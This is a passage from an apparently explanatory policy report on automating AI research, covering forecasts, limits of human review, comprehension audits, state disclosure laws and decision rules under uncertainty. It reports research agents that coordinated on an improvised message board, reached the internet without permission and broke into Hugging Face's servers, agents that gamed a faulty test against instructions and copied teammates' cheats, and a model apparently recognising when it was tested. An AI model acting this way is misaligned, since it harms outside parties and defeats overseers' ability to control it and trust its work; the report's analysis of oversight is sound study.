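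This is a large change to base on such an uncertain estimate, though it is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives. The group wrote quickly and said its modelling might contain mistakes, though it doubted that they would change the conclusion. Clark also relies on METR's time horizons, as did several of the researchers Field and his co-authors interviewed. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had measured something different.

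### How earlier forecasts did

In October, the writer Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18.

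Some forecasts were far too low or too late. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

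Epoch AI found smaller errors in forecasts made one year ahead. For the end of 2025, the median forecast on FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on several other tests, but too low by about 13 percentage points on simple computer use and by 20 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The size of the error therefore depends a good deal on which forecasts are scored, but the larger errors were still underestimates.

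Even people who follow AI for a living have underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The confidence interval on that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could not rule out that the model had already passed her forecast for December.

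*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In February, its authors graded their own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd still considers it one of the more accurate forecasts. People often misread its title. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

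This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that automated research is decades away, but a much weaker reason to believe in any particular year. Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark's past scores and check their predictions against a definite result. Full automation of AI research has never happened, and it would be hard to confirm because a company that preferred to have no human researchers would be unlikely to announce it. A score of 94% on mathematics problems doesn't show whether AI can do the tasks that people still do in AI research, and revenue shows mainly what customers will pay for.

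Forecasters may no longer be too slow by as much as they were, so moving every date earlier to make up for past errors could overcorrect. Todd says he went wrong partly because he set his early forecasts halfway between the old, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Over longer periods, some famous forecasts were far too early, such as Good's guess of 1978.

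Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to unusual questions, such as conditional ones. For example, a policymaker might ask how much more likely a catastrophe would become if a company automated all its research, but nobody can score the answer if no company ever does.

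### What 25 researchers told their interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. People who accept such an invitation have probably thought about self-improvement more than most AI researchers have, so counts of their views are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks.

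The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automating AI research would make every other AI risk worse. But Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, adds that 16 of the 25 interviewees were at some point sceptical that improvements would compound into a runaway process. Since 20 had ranked automated research among the gravest AI risks, at least 11 must have held both views. They apparently considered the danger grave despite their doubts about the mechanism, which is close to how supporters of early preparation argue.

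Of the 21 who gave a clear view of how AI would progress, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. The others expected major obstacles, such as AI's weakness at coming up with new ideas or telling good ones from bad. People at frontier companies mostly expected no major obstacles, and academics were more divided. Company researchers said they had seen confident objections repeatedly proved false. Academics replied that companies have investors to impress. One PhD student said that raising the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". In both workplaces one opinion is easier to express than the other, so neither group's majority view is very informative on its own.

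The researchers also disagreed about red lines, meaning thresholds that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A former frontier-company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A threshold based on a benchmark score is easy to enforce but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is very hard to measure. One frontier-company researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Others worried about timing, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

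Almost all of them favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Transparency is easier to agree on because nobody has to settle the date or the threshold first. But it doesn't stop anything by itself, and several of the objections to red lines also apply to any rule for when a government should act on what it has learned.

### More agreement on speed than on consequences

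METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out what would bring people with different views closer together. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

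Both groups then considered how their forecasts would change, supposing AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Success on RE-Bench, a test of day-long research tasks, would have given them little new information, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. This comparison is useful to a government deciding which tests to pay for.

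The groups differed far more about what would follow. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become as capable as people in all areas. The superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers, and to people stepping in.

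Todd's scoring only partly supports the experts over the superforecasters. Superforecasters did very badly on AI progress, but most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The recent record is therefore a reason to doubt superforecasters' views on how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to doubt their views on how that affects society. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the groups were tiny, the experts were not a representative sample, and individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

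### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants kept talking past one another because they had different models of automation in mind. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the tasks in AI research. Someone who expects an explosion thinks faster progress will soon let AI do the rest, while someone who expects a "fizzle" thinks each round of research will yield too little to drive the next. A third person cites Amdahl's law, under which the remaining 10% limits how much the whole process can speed up. A fourth thinks people will keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires, even as AI takes over the existing tasks.

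The same chart of rising automation could fit all four views. It would distinguish between them only later, when progress either took off or didn't, and by then a government might have lost its chance to act.

The most informative evidence may also come last. Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into levels, from engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy. At the time of their workshop, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Companies can't fully automate research until AI can do those tasks, but there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before it can. They suggest timing how long AI takes to get through each lower level, which is sensible but assumes that the top levels resemble the lower ones. Much of the evidence may also stay inside the companies. Of the 20 people in the interview study who gave a clear answer,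 half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only four expected public releases.

Even data from inside the companies would not show how automated research will affect the outside world. Toner and colleagues think this depends on how much new data an AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task and how far it can replace slow trial and error with simulation. An AI that learned quickly from little data could move from AI research into biology or business almost at once, whereas one that needed months of practice in each new field would give governments some time to respond. Companies could measure both abilities now, well before they automate their research.

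METR's pilot is a reason to be a little less pessimistic than Toner and colleagues, at least about speed, because its superforecasters named a result that would change their minds. So did most of the researchers in the interview study. One PhD student said an AI would have to propose a new way of training models after pretraining and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters, which is a demanding test with a clear answer. People might still not change their minds, because it is easy to explain afterwards why a test didn't measure what mattered. That would be harder if they had published the test, and how much they expected to change their views, before anyone knew the result.

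## Can people keep watch when a few direct many AI agents?

Nobody can say when AI research will run without people, but people could lose track of it well before then. If a company's AI agents produce more than its staff can read, the company may not know what the agents are doing, even if a human approves every important step.

Suppose ten people review the code that a company's agents write. Each can read 500 lines an hour with enough care to catch mistakes, so together they can read 40,000 lines in an eight-hour day. If the agents write 200,000 lines in that time, four-fifths of the code goes unread. After a five-day week, 800,000 lines are unread, which would take the team another 20 working days to review even if the agents stopped. The company can double the number of agents in minutes, which would leave nine-tenths of each day's code unread, but finding and training ten more reviewers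 takes months.

The company can either make the agents wait while ten people read their code, which limits the whole project to those people's reading speed, or use code that nobody has read. A rival that uses unread code could move up to five times as fast, at least until some of that code fails.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this strain in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the months up to June 2026. In the later period, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the earlier rate on code with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments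 per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This rough calculation fits the idea that human attention is more or less fixed.

Fewer comments could also mean that the code needs fewer. The frontier companies keep most of their own code private, but some of their staff also describe people reading less of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said people had still been reading the code about one generation of models earlier.

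### AI reviewers, summaries and samples

An AI reviewer could help by reading all 200,000 lines and passing the most suspicious fifth to the ten people, which is as much as they can manage. If it misses a fault, no person will read that line. It may also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, because companies often build both from the same or similar models. For that reason, Clymer and colleagues would not let developers rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

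Summaries let people follow all the work, but only in outline. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how short they would have to be. If 10,000 agents each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, together they write nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time can read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents then grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's AI computing power, the readable share falls to about a millionth by 2030, so the summaries would have to get shorter every year relative to the work they describe.

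Lermen counts everything the agents write, including reasoning and failed attempts, and no manager reads every draft. Agents may also run well below that speed. But even if only 1% of the output matters, a thousand readers could read only about 1% of the part that matters. Summarizing also removes details that would reveal a mistake. If an agent misreads an experiment and the summary repeats its conclusion, anyone who reads only the summary will miss the error. People also grow careless. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation which found that people stop double-checking once the first few results turn out to be right.

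Reviewing a random sample of the agents' work keeps people familiar with it. If a quarter of an agent team's changes are faulty, a reviewer who checks 17 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty change. If 5% are faulty, the reviewer has to check 90 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding recurring faults but not rare sabotage. To have a 99% chance of catching a single harmful change among 10,000, reviewers would have to check 9,900 of them.

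Companies can, and probably should, combine these methods. An AI reviewer could read everything while people check a random sample of what it passed to estimate how often it misses a problem. But this wouldn't ensure that anyone understands the work as a whole.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues want to test that understanding directly, through what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors inside the company would choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. At short notice, they would spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer for them. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to explain what they did, why,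 and how it might fail.

If the team failed, the company would have to stop using or releasing anything that depended on the work, even internally, until somebody could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, that part of the company would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The auditors would not blame individuals, because staff who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

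This would partly close a loophole in laws that require only human approval. A company that kept one employee just to sign off on each new model would fail the audit if that employee couldn't explain how the model worked. The audits would also limit how many agents a person could direct, since nobody could take on more work than they and their colleagues could explain. Unlike Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress, the audits come with a definite response to failure.

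However, staff can understand a change without knowing whether it is safe. The proposal doesn't ask them to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do that reliably. A team could pass every audit and still train a model with dangerous goals. Companies might also press auditors to be lenient, especially if they chose their own auditors. No frontier company has tried the idea, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that has no power to stop anything.

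### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI saw warning signs but did not grasp what they meant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the alarm to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

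In early July the agents' activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board's messages, but the people in charge did not know what the board had been for. Agents set up a new board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and about seven weeks after the first sighting. The company connected the agents to the attack the following day.

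The scale was also far beyond what a few people could follow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. At half a minute per message, one person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read them all. Even after the attack was over, people had trouble reading the record. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

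The incident also provides the best counterargument to the claim that oversight must fall behind, because it shows that AI speeds up oversight too. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had not been running them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it gives ordinary ChatGPT users would have made its agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

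OpenAI's calculation may overstate how well its monitors work, because an attack is easier to catch in hindsight. The monitors also depend on models writing out their reasoning in words, and Lermen points out that some researchers are developing models that reason in forms people can't read. Still, on this evidence OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage with tools it already had. Its weakness lay at least as much in deciding who had to act on a warning as in the monitors themselves. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a rule that would have been useful on 27 June.

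### When catching a cheat isn't enough

Most methods of review assume that catching bad work ends the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the bad test. A cheating agent wrote code designed to pass the bad test, even though its instructions forbade this.

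Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. The shared record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat too. This is most likely because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. A company would do better to remove cheats from the record before other agents read them.

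Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each, and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% were cheating after three rounds. Auditors who sample every few months could miss a change this fast, but a well-placed warning from another agent could slow it immediately.

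The experiments don't show how often this happens in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, although agents that continued in the same conversation often cheated again.

The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so better training may prevent the problem. But in another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A company would have to test its own agents, in teams, on the kind of work it gives them.

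### Does safety research speed up as much?

Better oversight depends partly on safety research, and Lermen argues that automation helps safety research less than capabilities research. An agent can improve a model's programming by trying many changes and keeping those that raise the model's test score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix real software problems, the best score rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a model is honest or would accept correction.

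One reason is that researchers disagree about how to define these qualities. Another is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of its Mythos model. In 29% of transcripts, the company found internal signs that the model knew it was being tested, although the model mentioned the possibility in only about 1%. An agent told to maximise a safety score might therefore produce a model that does well on tests but is no safer in use.

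Safety research can fall further behind even when AI speeds it up, if capability research speeds up modestly more. Suppose automation makes capability research twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. After a year, capability research will have advanced by two years' work and safety research by only 18 months', widening the gap by six months.

The difference between the two fields is not fixed, though. Some safety work, such as finding security flaws and testing monitors, has a fairly clear measure of success, as did the supervision problem that Anthropic gave its agents. A company can also move staff and compute to safety, as Anthropic began to do in November.

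Nobody knows how to score some questions, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders. Using AI to supervise AI is also circular. Companies want to do it because people can't read enough, but building an AI supervisor that people can trust is itself an unsolved problem in safety research. Until somebody solves it, people have to do some of the checking themselves, even though they are slow.

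### What companies must tell governments about internal models

People outside the companies have even less information, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if research speeds up. Even if the delay before release stayed the same, each month of it would contain more progress. Companies also build some models that they never release. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

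In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British government testing institutes had no way to track models that companies used only internally. California's SB 53, enacted that September, has changed this a little. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These companies must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

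They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Companies have to publish a report on a specific model only when they make it available to others, so a model like the one behind the July attack would not require a report.

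New York's RAISE Act is similar but somewhat stricter. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company that wants a different reporting schedule to get the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery.

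IFP observes that neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the July attack. This is because both define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which companies and officials could dispute for a long time. The time limit for reporting also starts only once a company knows of an incident, so the eight days in which OpenAI failed to notice the break-in would not have counted.

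Both laws have the weakness of any fixed compute threshold, and both let a company start using a model internally without the state's permission. They give officials some useful information but no chance to object before that use begins.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents. But they must give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model only when they put it on the European market. The Act's preamble says that using a model purely for internal processes doesn't count as putting it on the market, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either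 way about whether this exemption covers agents that build the company's next product.

### How a few people could gain too much power

Even agents that obey perfectly could be dangerous if very few people give the orders. Large organisations restrain their leaders partly because big projects need many workers, any of whom can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Suppose a company's leaders plan something illegal that takes 500 employees, and each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is more than 99%. If ten employees and many obedient agents can do the same work, that chance falls below 10%.

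This is already partly happening at the frontier companies, where a few senior people keep the authority to decide while the number of agents below them grows. The companies also have the best models to themselves for a time. Toner and colleagues warn that a growing gap between those models and the ones available to others would increase the imbalance of power between the leading companies and everyone else.

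It is conjecture that anyone will use these advantages to escape the control of courts, shareholders or voters. None of the evidence described here shows that a company's leaders are trying to do so or could succeed. They would still depend on chips, electricity and customers, and at present several companies have models of similar strength, so each has a reason to expose the others. The danger would be greater if one company pulled far ahead, which depends on whether faster AI research makes further research faster still.

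Nobody knows how often agents would refuse an improper order, either. The July attack gives mixed evidence. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted whether it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead because another agent had posted the word "GO". Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. A few refusals can't stop a project if the operator can replace the agents that refuse, and an agent can't resign and go to a newspaper. But agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, a fuller record than most human conspirators leave. Outside evaluators could search it for improper orders if the company's leaders couldn't choose which parts the evaluators saw.

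Current law barely addresses this problem. In California and New York, a model poses a "catastrophic risk" if it could help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. If a company's leaders used obedient agents to spy on rivals or manipulate officials, people would be overseeing the work and the agents would be under control. The company would therefore not have to mention the risk in its confidential summaries, though the conduct might break other laws.

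## How to decide when the probabilities are unknown

A government can often decide whether to guard against a danger without knowing exactly how likely it is. It only needs to know whether the probability is above a certain level, which can be very low if the measure is cheap. So people who disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion may still agree on some policies. Economists and philosophers have also proposed rules for cases in which nobody can give even a rough probability, though each rule has some odd consequences.

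### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening. Its expected loss is the cost multiplied by the probability, or $100 billion. A measure that removes a fifth of the risk saves $20 billion on average, so a government that goes by averages would pay up to $20 billion for it. The same calculation can start from the cost of a measure and give the probability at which it breaks even:

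break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's annual output. A government could fund a testing body with $84 million a year, the budget IFP wants for CAISI. If the body removed only 0.1% of the risk, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of catastrophe was above about 0.8% a year. A government-imposed slowdown that cost $500 billion and removed 20% of the risk would pay for itself only if the chance of catastrophe during the period it covered was above 25%.

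Someone who puts the chance at 5% should therefore support the testing body and oppose the slowdown. The slowdown removes 200 times as much of the risk but costs about 6,000 times as much. Whether the danger is likely enough to justify acting depends on the action.

Apart from the $84 million, all these inputs are invented, and the results change a great deal with them.

| Measure | Cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
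|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | $84 million a year | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.84% a year |
| Testing body | $84 million a year | $10 trillion | 0.01% | 8.4% a year |
| Testing body | $84 million a year | $100 trillion | 0.1% | 0.084% a year |
| Slowdown | $500 billion | $10 trillion | 20% | 25% |
| Slowdown | $500 billion | $10 trillion | 5% | 100% |
| Slowdown | $500 billion | $100 trillion | 20% | 2.5% |
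| Slowdown | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 20% | 5% |

People argue much more about the probability of catastrophe than about the share of the risk that a measure would remove, although an error in either matters equally. If the slowdown removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worth $500 billion only if the catastrophe were otherwise certain.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Ten trillion dollars is far too low for human extinction. If a government valued each of about eight billion lives at $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, and the slowdown would break even at a probability of about 0.03%. Amodei's 25% estimate would barely justify the slowdown if the loss were $10 trillion, but he presumably had something much worse in mind.

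The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when regulators know the range of possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. He gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which regulators should adopt because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is too wide. If a technology might bring nothing or trillions of dollars, and might do no harm or cause human extinction, almost any policy could turn out to be right.

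### When nobody can name a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, as in a casino, from uncertainty, which they can't. Sunstein thinks AI may be a case of uncertainty, because nobody has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of "horrific harm" from it within 50 years is 10% or 60%. Some economists reply that people reveal the probabilities they assign whenever they make a choice. Sunstein answers that choices don't prove knowledge of the odds, since his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers.

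John Maynard Keynes wrote that people usually cope with such uncertainty by assuming the future will resemble the present, trusting that market prices already reflect what is coming, or copying everyone else. He thought all three were likely to fail when they mattered most. All three are common in arguments about AI, for instance when people say that earlier technologies never caused a catastrophe.

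Another old approach is to treat every outcome as equally likely if there is no reason to favour one. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result depends on how people list the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If somebody splits catastrophe into extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment, it rises to 75%, even though the evidence is the same.

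Other rules try to do without probabilities. To compare them, suppose the $500 billion slowdown is certain to cut the harm from $10 trillion to $8 trillion if the danger is real, and achieves nothing if it isn't.

| Choice | Total loss if the danger is real | Total loss if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 trillion | $0 |
| Slow down | $8.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $10 trillion if the government does nothing and $8.5 trillion if it slows down, so a government that follows maximin slows down.

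The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, illustrates the appeal of maximin with a choice between two gambles. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is plainly better. Gardiner borrows three conditions from John Rawls for when maximin makes sense: nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the other choices could have unacceptable results. He adds that the threat must be credible.

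The testing body nearly meets the condition that people give up little they value, because $84 million is trivial for a national government. The slowdown and a ban on the best models don't meet it, because both could delay medicines and other things people value a great deal. Sunstein also points out that a society might face 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to remove each one, it might have nothing left for ordinary dangers it knew were 90% likely.

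Maximin is also a poor guide to measures that make a disaster less likely without ruling it out, as most AI safety measures do. Suppose the slowdown makes the catastrophe a fifth less likely but no smaller. The worst outcome of slowing down is then a catastrophe plus a $500 billion bill, which is worse than a catastrophe alone. Under maximin, the government should therefore do nothing, because the rule ignores the reduction in probability.

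Precautionary principles turn the advice "better safe than sorry" into policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of their appeal to substances such as asbestos. Regulators often disregarded possible harm for lack of a proven causal link, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The strongest versions require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely, and put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls such a principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids both regulating and doing nothing, since each creates risks.

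Sunstein prefers a narrower version. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that governments should take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, and politicians may put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. The principle can correct a bias towards doing too little, but it doesn't show how much to spend, which is what the dispute over AI is mostly about. Sunstein's later work helps somewhat by weighing how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives against how much people lose by avoiding it. This comparison is often possible without probabilities.

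**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the actual outcome and the best one the decision-maker could have achieved by knowing the truth. A government that does nothing loses $1.5 trillion more than it had to if the danger is real, while one that slows down wastes $0.5 trillion if it isn't. Doing nothing has the larger possible regret, so a government following this rule slows down.

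This seems more balanced than maximin because it counts the cost of needless caution. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the government could also speed up AI, which would gain $3 trillion if the danger isn't real and lose $20 trillion if it is. The largest regret is now $11.5 trillion for speeding up, $3.5 trillion for slowing down and $3 trillion for doing nothing. The government rejects speeding up, as it should, but also switches from slowing down to doing nothing. A rule is hard to defend if a reckless proposal can change the choice between two sensible ones.

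**Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule**, published by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, is for people who can give a range for a probability but not a single figure. They work out the expected result of each choice under every probability in the range, then pick the choice whose worst expected result is best. If a government thinks the chance that the danger is real is between 1% and 30%, it decides as though the chance were 30%. That is above the 25% break-even level, so it slows the research. If its range stops at 20%, it does nothing.

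The rule suits a government whose experts disagree, but it bases the decision only on the most pessimistic expert's estimate. Someone therefore has to decide whose estimates to take seriously, and much of the dispute over AI is about that. The rule also leads to the same choice here whether the estimates range from 1% to 30% or from 29% to 30%, though the first range gives far more reason for hope.

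A government that adopts one of these rules because it doesn't know the odds still behaves as though it had chosen a probability. In this example, it acts whenever the break-even probability is below 100% under maximin, below 50% under minimax regret, and below the highest probability in the range under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. It should check whether it would defend that choice publicly.

In **robust decision making**, a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts use computer models to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for policies that do tolerably well in most of these futures, find out what the failures have in common, and revise the policies accordingly.

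Suppose, for example, that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the loss could be $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $100 trillion, and each measure works either as well as assumed above or only a tenth as well. The slowdown pays for itself in one of the six possible futures, and the testing body in three. If the loss is $10 trillion, the testing body pays for itself only if it works well, so the analysts would next ask how to make it work better, perhaps by giving its staff access to unreleased models.

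This is the most practical of these approaches because it helps people improve a policy as well as choose one. Its weakness is that analysts have to choose which futures to include and what counts as doing tolerably well. If they leave out the worst futures, almost any policy will look robust. The method was used early on to plan water supplies, which can be modeled from decades of records, but nobody has a tested model of an intelligence explosion.

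### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations assume a limit to the possible loss. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens without one, using climate change as his example. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other disasters that might be as bad.

His argument depends on the difference between thin and fat tails. On the thin-tailed bell curve, extreme results become rare very quickly. A result more than three standard deviations above the average occurs only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021). On a fat-tailed curve, the probability falls much more slowly. For example, the Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom looks much like a bell curve near the middle, but a result that extreme occurs about 0.7% of the time. The probability of a result more than ten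 standard deviations above the average is about one in 4,800 on this curve, compared with less than one in 100 billion trillion on the bell curve.

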